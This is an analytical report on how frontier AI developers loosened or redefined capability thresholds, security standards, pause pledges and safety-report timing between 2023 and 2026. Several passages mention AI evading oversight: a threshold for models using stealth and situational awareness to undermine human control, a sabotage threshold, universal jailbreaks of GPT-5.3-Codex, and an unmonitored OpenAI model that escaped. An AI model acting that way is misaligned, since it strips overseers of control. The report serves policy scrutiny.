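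Google DeepMind came to the opposite conclusion five months later. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a new CCL for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind also requires severe harm, but it thinks manipulation could cause it. Its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, was below this and every other CCL.

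Removing the persuasion category did not affect whether OpenAI could release its existing models, because they were all rated Medium. But o3 and its successors received no persuasion rating, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them would have reached the old High level.

### Levels below the main threshold

OpenAI also dropped its Low and Medium levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is mostly fair, since moving from Low to Medium required no new safeguards. But OpenAI had also allowed a release only if the remaining risk was Medium or lower. The ratings also showed the public that risk was rising when o1-preview received a Medium for CBRN weapons after GPT-4o's Low. Under the new system, both models would be classed as below High.

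A year later, in version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels (TCLs) below its critical capability levels (CCLs). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, explains that TCLs concern harm that is "significant" but less than the "severe" harm that CCLs concern. When a model reaches a TCL, Google must assess the risk and take proportionate measures, even if the CCL is still far off. An alert threshold only warns that a model may be approaching a CCL.

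There are two TCLs. The one for CBRN weapons is almost identical to the corresponding CCL, but refers to "significant" rather than "severe" harm. The GovAI post criticizes Google for not explaining how the two levels differ in practice. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assesses the model against each level separately. Among earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is the most obvious candidate for the lower level because it had set off the CBRN alert, but whether it would have qualified depends on where "significant" harm begins.

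The other TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand its circumstances and get around oversight. In February 2025, Google DeepMind already had an exploratory CCL for models with enough of both that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The 2026 TCL uses very similar words. According to the GovAI post, the CCLs in the same part of the framework now focus on models that speed up or automate AI development. Google therefore seems to have moved this danger from the severe level down to the significant one, which seems an odd choice for models that could undermine human control. The move would not have changed Gemini 3 Pro's verdict, as the model was below the old CCL.

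### Nuclear weapons and self-replication

In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "Research Categories", a list of risks it studies without setting High or Critical levels. It expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, but argued that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

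These reasons are convincing for nuclear weapons but much less so for radiological ones. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so it needs neither a secret design nor fissile material. OpenAI said little about radiological weapons except that its nuclear work also informs its work on them.

Anthropic narrowed its thresholds in the same way. The one it applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 covered all CBRN weapons, but by version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026, its weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological ones. In its public list of changes, Anthropic describes the February rewrite, which introduced the new thresholds, only as comprehensive. Neither company's change would have altered its best-known verdict, because the verdicts on o3 and Opus 4 were based on biological risk. Google continued to cover all four kinds of CBRN weapon.

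The three companies also gave up their separate thresholds for autonomy, which had covered models that can act or copy themselves without human help.

- Google DeepMind removed its Autonomy category in February 2025. It said that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that the remaining risk of misuse did not call for stronger safeguards at release.
- OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category in April 2025. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research list, because its threat models for them were not yet mature enough.
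- Anthropic's first policy had a numerical threshold for autonomous replication. By April 2026 this was gone, and the policy instead had a threshold for models with enough access and ability to sabotage the organisations that rely on them.

Anthropic changed the tests for its autonomy threshold before it changed the threshold's wording. In a review published in October 2024, it acknowledged that it had replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment to do so. Anthropic thought the new tests were better. But this threshold had the clearest pass mark, and once the tasks changed, nobody could say whether a later model would have passed the original ones.

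OpenAI's decision left it without a threshold for long-range autonomy, which became the central issue in the February 2026 dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### OpenAI's biology and cyber levels

OpenAI changed the main wording of its High level for biology only slightly. In 2023 it required "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training, and since 2025 it has required "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. OpenAI made a larger change to the criterion for experts. Under the 2023 text, a model could also reach High by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Enabling novel threats now counts only toward the Critical level, and a threat developed by an expert must be "highly dangerous", comparable to the worst class of biological agents.

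This made High harder to reach in one respect. A model that helped experts create a new but less dangerous agent would have qualified under the old text but might not under the new one. No OpenAI model was rated High at the time of the change. The published case for keeping o3 below High concerned help for novices with known threats, so it is unclear from that case whether o3 would have met the old condition about experts.

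OpenAI's High threshold for cyber became easier to reach. The 2023 text required a model to develop valuable exploits against hardened targets, or carry out operations involving such work, without human help. The 2025 text requires a model only to automate either attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High under the 2025 wording, but the model might not have met the 2023 threshold, since it had solved none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios.

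OpenAI has kept essentially the same wording for the Critical cyber level since 2023, so it did not make the level easier or harder to reach before deciding that Astra had reached it. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", but when OpenAI explained its decision publicly in September 2026, it said Astra could work "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed occasional guidance would meet only the second, looser condition. If OpenAI relied on that condition, it made the threshold easier to meet and so brought stricter safeguards into force.

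### Google DeepMind's redefined CBRN and cyber levels

Google DeepMind's framework previously based its biology and cyber thresholds (CCLs) on how much a model would help an attacker. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, made them depend on how much additional harm would result.

| Threshold | February 2025 | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | "Significantly assist a low-resourced actor", with a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Enable actors with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of attacks that cause severe harm (paraphrase of the April 2026 text) |
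| Cyber | Help with high-impact attacks that cuts their cost by "an order of magnitude or more" | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Suppose a model raises a small group's chance of carrying out a biological attack from 0.01% to 0.1%. Most people would call that tenfold increase in ability substantial. But if ten such groups try each year, the model adds only about one successful attack every 110 years. Whether that counts as severe depends on the number of victims and on a cut-off that Google has not published.

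The CBRN threshold therefore probably became harder to reach. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had described its CCLs as deliberately conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. In September, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. However, one change makes the threshold easier to reach, because it now also covers attackers with moderate resources. A model that helped only them might not have met the old definition.

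The new cyber threshold could be easier or harder to meet than the old one, depending on the attack. Suppose attackers have $10 million a year to spend on attacks that each cost $1 million and cause $500 million in damage. A model that halves the cost lets them carry out 20 attacks instead of 10, which adds $5 billion in damage. That falls far short of the old standard of a tenfold saving but might well meet the new one. But if only one group wants to carry out a certain attack and can already afford it, a tenfold saving would meet the old standard and may add almost no harm.

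Google's new cyber standard is closer to what people care about, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Under the old text, they could have asked Google for its estimate of the cost saving. Now they would also need its assumptions about the number of attackers, their targets and the damage, and how much harm it considers severe. In June 2026, xAI also replaced its published numerical limits with overall judgement.

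Deep Think is the existing model whose CBRN verdict might have depended on the wording. Google did not publish the analysis that cleared the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the February text would have led to the same result. In cyber, Gemini 3 Pro would probably have been below the old threshold too, since it failed all the simulated attacks, but this is an inference because there is no published cost estimate.

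### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has used three different descriptions of its upper threshold for biological weapons since March 2025.

| Version | Who gets help | How much help | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Moderately resourced state programs" | "Substantially uplift" their ability to develop CBRN weapons | No comparison in Anthropic's summary |
| April 2026 | Threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "Significantly help" them make and use chemical or biological weapons | "Far beyond" COVID-19 |
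| July 2026 | A "well-resourced team" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

The second description, from the February 2026 rewrite, no longer limited the threshold to state programmes. The third came mainly from a revision on 26 May 2026, which Anthropic said was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, notes that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.8.

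Anthropic added much of the detail in the July text. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To meet the threshold, the model must enable the team to complete the whole process, from designing an agent to spreading it, when it would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

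This is more than a clarification, because a model can help significantly without replacing a specialist. A model that saved a team months of design work but could not help with dispersal might have met the April description of help but not the July one, so Zvi was right that the new standard of help is harder to meet. However, the standard of harm was lower by July. It included weapons that could cause another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which the April standard did not. As a result, a model that gives partial help with an extremely destructive weapon is now less likely to reach the threshold, while one that can replace a specialist in making a COVID-scale weapon is more likely to.

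No published result shows whether Opus 4.8 would have received a different verdict under the April text. The wording was more likely to matter for the stronger Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged to be below the new threshold but close to it. Mythos 5 might have met the April text's standard for help, because the estimated time savings in Anthropic's crop-protection exercise look like significant help for an expert-backed team. But crop protection is not weapons work, and the April text also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so the evidence does not show that Mythos 5 would have met the whole threshold.

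In both April and July, Anthropic's planned safeguards for this threshold were protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model. Anthropic also put extra classifiers on Claude Fable 5 without declaring the threshold met, so the wording probably made little difference to that model's users.

### Revisions still under way

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was writing a new version of its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company's reason, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI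 does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026, so it is too early to say whether the rewrite will change the thresholds or only the safeguards attached to them.

Anthropic may also revise its policy again. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was considering changes to keep people in control of how it develops frontier models. Zinner reports that Anthropic then declared its AI research threshold met on 10 November, so it would be writing any such changes after reaching that threshold.

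## Which promised safeguards and pauses were loosened?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened thresholds without moving them, by reducing what has to happen when a model reaches one. Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security has to stop, and later dropped its promise to pause unilaterally when safeguards were not ready. OpenAI replaced a fixed limit on the risk from a released model with a judgement about whether the model's safeguards reduce the risk enough.

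Some early changes concerned testing. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It argued that rushed testers are worse at bringing out what a model can do. In one risk area, it had also not designed its tests to establish the promised sixfold buffer, because it could not yet predict precisely enough how fast capabilities would grow. As Anthropic argued, these lapses probably did little harm in 2024. But a long interval becomes more dangerous when models improve faster, because a model may cross a threshold between rounds.

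### Which thieves ASL-3 security has to stop

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard lists the kinds of attackers who should be unable to steal a model's weights. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the company changed a footnote about insiders. The old text explicitly excluded from this list only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled people inside the company whom a foreign government has recruited or coerced. The new text excludes all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

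A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. The old wording required Anthropic's security to be able to stop an engineer who runs these systems from selling a copy of Claude. The new wording does not, though it still requires security to stop an accountant who has no such access.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that model theft adds little to the risk of amateurs using a model to make weapons, and that the risk from a model that automates entry-level research doesn't depend on theft. The first point is plausible, because a small terrorist group is more likely to try to jailbreak the model than to recruit an Anthropic engineer to help steal it.

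Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed, arguing that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and copies could then spread to people who want them for weapons. Criminals also often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company that cannot stop its own engineer may struggle to stop organised criminals, whom the standard still covers. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion applied to.

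Greenblatt also thought the timing suggested that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic had reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security already met the old standard, it had little reason to lower the standard. But he allowed for some innocent explanations:

- Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep, such as deleting all copies of the weights outside secure storage.
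- A late security review may have found weaknesses, which Anthropic covered with temporary measures until it changed the policy.
- Anthropic may have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because it would mean that the company had decided in the last week before release.

Anthropic's public list of changes omits both the date of the conclusion about Opus 4 and the reason for the timing, so it doesn't settle the question. The coincidence is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of a breach, because a company about to apply a standard for the first time is also likely to discover which parts of it are impractical. Greenblatt did not think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal, and he considered most other developers' policies worse. His main complaint was that outsiders had to trust that Anthropic was complying.

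Claude runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the ASL-3 standard covers theft by corporate espionage teams. Oliver Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues that an executive at one of these companies could order such a team to copy the weights from machines the company physically controls, and that Anthropic probably could not prevent this. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, answered that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, replied that the May footnote had put this kind of theft out of scope. He read "insiders" as a term that can include people at other companies who have authorised access.

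Habryka objected that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he thought such a theft unlikely. Habryka also thought it unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But on Karnofsky's reading, a revision that Anthropic had called minor could exclude theft by executives at companies that develop competing models.

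Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. He also concluded that making the policy so detailed was probably a mistake, because developers cannot know in advance which details will matter. The next version of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, was much less specific. But according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it requires security against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

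### The promise to define ASL-4

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Before training an ASL-3 model, it would describe the capabilities that call for ASL-4 and the "warning sign evaluations" that test whether a model is getting close to them. Defining the next level in advance prevents a company from adjusting the definition to suit a model it has already built.

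On the day Opus 4 launched, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of dropping its promise to define the next safety level in advance. His article in Obsolete, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, points out that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and had ruled out ASL-4, although its policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Since October 2024, Anthropic had used the levels as names for sets of safeguards and had no longer made that promise.

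After Lovely published the article, Anthropic added that its policy did define the capabilities that would require more than ASL-3. Someone from Anthropic's side also replied on an online forum that his claim was false. The policy contained one such threshold for weapons and another for AI research, and the company had tested Opus 4 against both before releasing it.

Anthropic was right about the thresholds, which it had set out in March 2025, but Lovely was right that the policy lacked the warning sign evaluations. Anthropic described its ASL-4 tests in the Opus 4 system card, but it published the card with the model, so outsiders could not check whether it had chosen the tests and cut-offs before seeing the scores.

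In the March 2025 revision, Anthropic also promised to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. This promise is weaker than the original because the company no longer has to finish the work before it trains the model, and it can re-evaluate a threshold without writing any new tests.

Lovely also criticised how Anthropic disclosed the change. The main list of revisions on Anthropic's website does not mention that the 2023 promise was removed. Readers could find this only in a linked, marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. Anthropic answered that it cannot change the policy at will because its board must approve every revision. Board approval makes a careless change less likely, but it does not help a reader who relied on the original promise and saw only the summary.

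### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first policy required it to pause if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready, normally regardless of what its competitors were doing. But Greenblatt noted in 2025 that the policy contained an exit clause, which Anthropic could use if it thought the case for going ahead outweighed the risks.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule in version 3.0 of its policy. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. It kept the ASL-3 protections, but for stronger models it no longer sets out a fixed package of safeguards for each level. The new standard is a "strong argument" that the developer has contained the risk. Zvi describes how far Anthropic binds itself to that standard:

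| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead over its competitors | To meet the standard of a strong argument itself |
| Its competitors have strong safety measures | To match those measures at least, though a serious attempt that fails need not delay it |
| A close competitor has weaker safety measures | Nothing specific; Zvi expects Anthropic to go ahead |

Zvi considers the last of these situations the most likely. It is also the one in which a unilateral pause would cost Anthropic most.

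Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections. That depends on how many would-be attackers would switch to the less careful companies. Suppose 100 would-be attackers use Anthropic's model and 100 use a competitor's. Each has a 1% chance of success with Anthropic's unfinished safeguards and a 2% chance with the competitor's weaker ones, so the expected number of successful attacks is three. If Anthropic withdraws its model and all 100 of its attackers switch, the expected number rises to four. If only 50 switch, it stays at three, and if fewer than 50 switch, the pause reduces the harm.

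The example leaves out effects that are harder to count. Anthropic might lose its influence over the rest of the industry if it paused, or the pause might put pressure on other companies and governments to act. The example also covers only misuse. If the danger comes from the model acting on its own, it matters much less that attackers can switch to another model, and a pause removes the danger from Anthropic's own model while it lasts.

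Critics could accept this argument and still object to the new rule. Zvi thinks the main purpose of the ASL system was to force Anthropic to either keep a difficult promise or admit breaking it. Under the new policy, Anthropic must make a strong argument, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. He sees no fixed check that a model must pass before release, and he fears that Anthropic will stop maintaining its practical ability to pause. The obvious alternative is to have a government judge these arguments, but he accepts as fair the objection that it could use this power as leverage over companies for other purposes.

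Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, argues that if Anthropic is ahead and still doesn't follow the rules it recommends for everyone, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

Karnofsky defended the new approach, which requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering the risks of all its models together. No conclusion in the report automatically blocks a release, and Karnofsky thinks this makes the company more likely to write honestly. He has a point, because a developer that must stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find it. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met, under a policy that did not require it to stop. That fits his argument, although nobody can know what it would have declared under the old policy. But honesty about a danger is only useful if someone acts on it, and the new policy leaves that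 decision to Anthropic too.

The policy does add some checks. If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because a model adds little to the risk that competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Under version 3.2, from late April, the Trust can also ask for an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers.

Earlier that month, in version 3.1, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", even where the policy did not require it, and said this had also been true of version 3.0. The clarification corrects a possible misreading but does not restore the old pledge, since every company is free to pause. Anthropic used that freedom when it postponed its next training run in November 2026. The delay was a real sacrifice, and it shows that a company with no duty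 to pause may still do so. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy, or accused Anthropic of a breach if it had carried on.

### OpenAI's limits on release and development

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed a model to be released only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to be developed further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In biology, for example, "medium" meant that the model gave useful help to experts but not to people with basic training. OpenAI planned to check the remaining risk by running its capability tests on the model both with and without safeguards.

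In April 2025, OpenAI removed the ceiling. A model rated High now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The company also changed several of the checks that support these decisions.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a High model | Only if the remaining risk is medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
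| How OpenAI checks its safeguards | It repeats the capability tests on the protected model | It assesses each safeguard separately |
| Tests during development | At least whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a suitable point, if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the tests and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
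| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | Lower priority than continuous attempts to break the safeguards |

In its list of changes, OpenAI called the old method of repeating capability tests "flawed" but did not explain the flaw. One problem, as with xAI's limit on answers, is that a model that refuses the test questions may still answer them when jailbroken. The tests also don't measure safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring accounts and banning users. Checking each safeguard separately is better.

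OpenAI could have adopted the better method of assessing each safeguard and still kept its ceiling by promising that the remaining risk would be no higher than medium. "Sufficiently" does not specify a level of risk, so two people could agree on everything about a model's safeguards and still disagree about whether OpenAI may release it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 despite several known universal jailbreaks, relying partly on detection and bans, which fits the 2025 rule. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI was supposed to test the model with its safeguards in place, in the worst case it knew of. If the model was really High, a test with one of those jailbreaks might have put it at High again, which would have barred its release.

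The 2025 rule for Critical models is stricter in one way. Under the 2023 framework, development could continue once safeguards had brought the risk down to "high". In OpenAI's example, if a model was forecast to reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, the company would stop training it until it had safeguards, and outside auditors would confirm that they were sufficient. The 2025 framework more plainly requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

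Press reports about Astra disagreed on whether OpenAI's framework called for a pause or only a slowdown. The wording supports a pause, but OpenAI can end it by specifying the standard, and the framework does not require it to publish that standard or get outside approval for it. After announcing on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI continued the work that met its new security rules. It may have regarded those rules as the missing standard, or thought that the duty to halt would begin only with the formal determination on 1 September. OpenAI did not say which in its August announcement.

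### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The rewrite that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 would combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release. OpenAI made the change partly because the Hugging Face incident had exposed a gap in its monitoring. Constantin reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated the model's abilities.

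OpenAI has since described stricter practices. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard "an aspirational north star". It said it was still working on a framework to formalise these practices.

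OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) followed on 18 November. By then the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It also thought developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

In practice, OpenAI was therefore more careful in the autumn of 2026 than its April 2025 framework required. But until it publishes the new version, it can relax these measures without amending a formal promise. Its November blog post is also weaker than the existing framework on one point. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to review every release the framework covers, but OpenAI wrote in the post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This may be loose wording, and the next version of the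 framework should show whether OpenAI meant it.

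## Were safety documents published when the models were released?

Developers often published safety documents when they released their models, but not always. Between February 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta each released at least one model days or weeks before publishing its safety report, and OpenAI released one model with no plan to publish a report.

Developers publish most of their determinations in system cards and model cards. Until a card appears, nobody outside the company can tell whether it tested the model against its thresholds, or what it found. The company may have finished its tests and been slow to write them up, or it may have released the model before finishing them, which is much more dangerous.

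A late report is also useful for less time before a newer version replaces the one it describes. Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published detailed test results on 28 April. A newer version replaced it on 6 May, going by the dates in the version names. The public therefore had no detailed results for 34 of the 42 days when the first version was the newest.

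### What the companies promised in Seoul

The UK and South Korea announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later, according to METR.

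AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments companies made at the summit. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It also promised to check whether a model had breached a threshold and how close it was to doing so. In the extreme, it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

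Three of the eight numbered paragraphs matter most for the dispute over late reports:

- In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider the results of outside tests where appropriate.
- In paragraph VII, they promise "public transparency" about how they carry out the other commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
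- In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments help to assess the risks of their models.

The text doesn't define deployment or set a deadline for reporting on a model. It doesn't clearly require a separate report for each model, so a company could argue that a general description of its procedures is transparent enough. The best argument against this is the text's final sentence: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Each model needs a published report if the public should be able to make that assessment, but a confidential one would be enough if only the company or its government needs to.

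The companies also had to work out who should receive which information. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses this question for the period before training, when there is no model to test yet.

In 2023, a year before the Seoul commitments, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on major model releases. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) mentions both pledges. The 2023 promise is a better basis for complaints about a missing document because it more explicitly links reports to releases.

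### Seven late or missing reports

Most of the releases in the table drew public criticism. The table includes Gemini 4 Argon because its report also came out after the model, although Google had released the model only to approved partners.

| Model | Release | First detailed safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April 2025, detailed results on 28 April | 22 days for the card, 34 for the results |
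| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | OpenAI announced that it would not publish one | No report |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | 23 to 53 days |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Report dated 28 April 2026 | 20 days |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | None at release, model card later | Not known |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | October 2026 | 1 to 31 days |

OpenAI told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing" on deep research. It published the system card 22 days after the release, so people who used the tool before then did not have the card's "on the cusp" warning about biological threats.

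xAI released Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025) reports. TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had still not published a safety report. Since xAI's model card also dates from August, either the card appeared in the last days of the month or TIME had missed it.

Meta launched Muse Spark before publishing the risk assessment that showed why the model needed safeguards. In its launch-day post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta wrote that its tests "demonstrate strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured", and referred readers to its Safety & Preparedness Report for details. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 20 days later, Meta assessed the model without safeguards as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because it could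 not rule out that the model would contribute to the harms described in its framework. It judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

Meta's launch post did not mention the high-risk assessment. Unless Meta had also published an earlier version of the report, the public learned that one of the company's models had reached a danger threshold nearly three weeks after the launch. Meta says the safeguards were in place from the start, but the delay kept outsiders from questioning them or the assessment while the launch was still news.

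Meta published its next reports more promptly. On 3 June 2026 it released a separate report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, even though Meta (2026) concluded that the mode brought no qualitatively new risks. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 is dated 9 July, the day that model came out.

Google had taken a narrower view of its duties earlier that year, when it upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing safety results the same day. It said the upgrade's greater capability did not bring it under the Frontier Safety Framework, although it had run extra tests and promised to share the results. Longer reasoning can make a model much more capable without changing its weights, so Meta's approach is safer.

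### The parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The activist group PauseAI UK organised the letter, which now has 63 signatories from the Westminster parliament and the devolved legislatures. The signatories include Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

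PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) makes two main complaints. Google had released the model without a safety report, and it had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had tested it. The signatories asked Google to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for future safety reports
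- name the governments and outside groups that test each model, and say when they do so.

Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the institute. But it had given the institute the model only after releasing it. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model.

Google had explained the missing report in April. Tulsee Doshi, who leads product development for Gemini, said the model was an "experimental" release. Google gives such models a limited release to collect feedback and improve them, she said, and publishes a model card when it launches the finished product. She added that Google had already run safety tests.

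This is reasonable for a small trial, because the finished model may differ from the one in an early report. But days before Doshi's explanation, Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, and said it wanted to get its "most intelligent model into more people's hands asap". It could also have published a card immediately and revised it later, as it did in April and May.

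The Seoul text has no exception for experimental models. If "deploying" has its ordinary meaning, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and had to assess its risks before then. But Paragraph I does not require a company to publish that assessment, so the late model card does not prove that Google broke it.

Google may not have finished its dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level. The company's alert thresholds are meant to allow this kind of inference. The inference turned out to be right, although the model did set off the company's first cyber alert.

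PauseAI argues in a background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I by publishing late, and explicitly broke paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments had helped to test the model.

The complaint under paragraph VIII is the stronger one. Google mentioned "third party external testers" in the update of 28 April but did not name them, and confirmed the institute's role only in August, five months after the release. Naming a tester would hardly have increased the risk or revealed a commercial secret, so the exceptions in paragraph VII don't seem to apply. Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII requires a company to explain its general process, not name each model's testers. That reading is possible, but it would make the paragraph nearly useless to anyone who wants to know about a particular release.

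Google did not break the commitments by giving the institute late access. The commitments require outside testing only "as appropriate", and the institute is British, so it is not part of Google's home government, which is American.

In July, an MP asked the British government to assess Google's compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed Google's latest framework but made no finding about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commitments give no government or other body the task of deciding whether a company has broken them.

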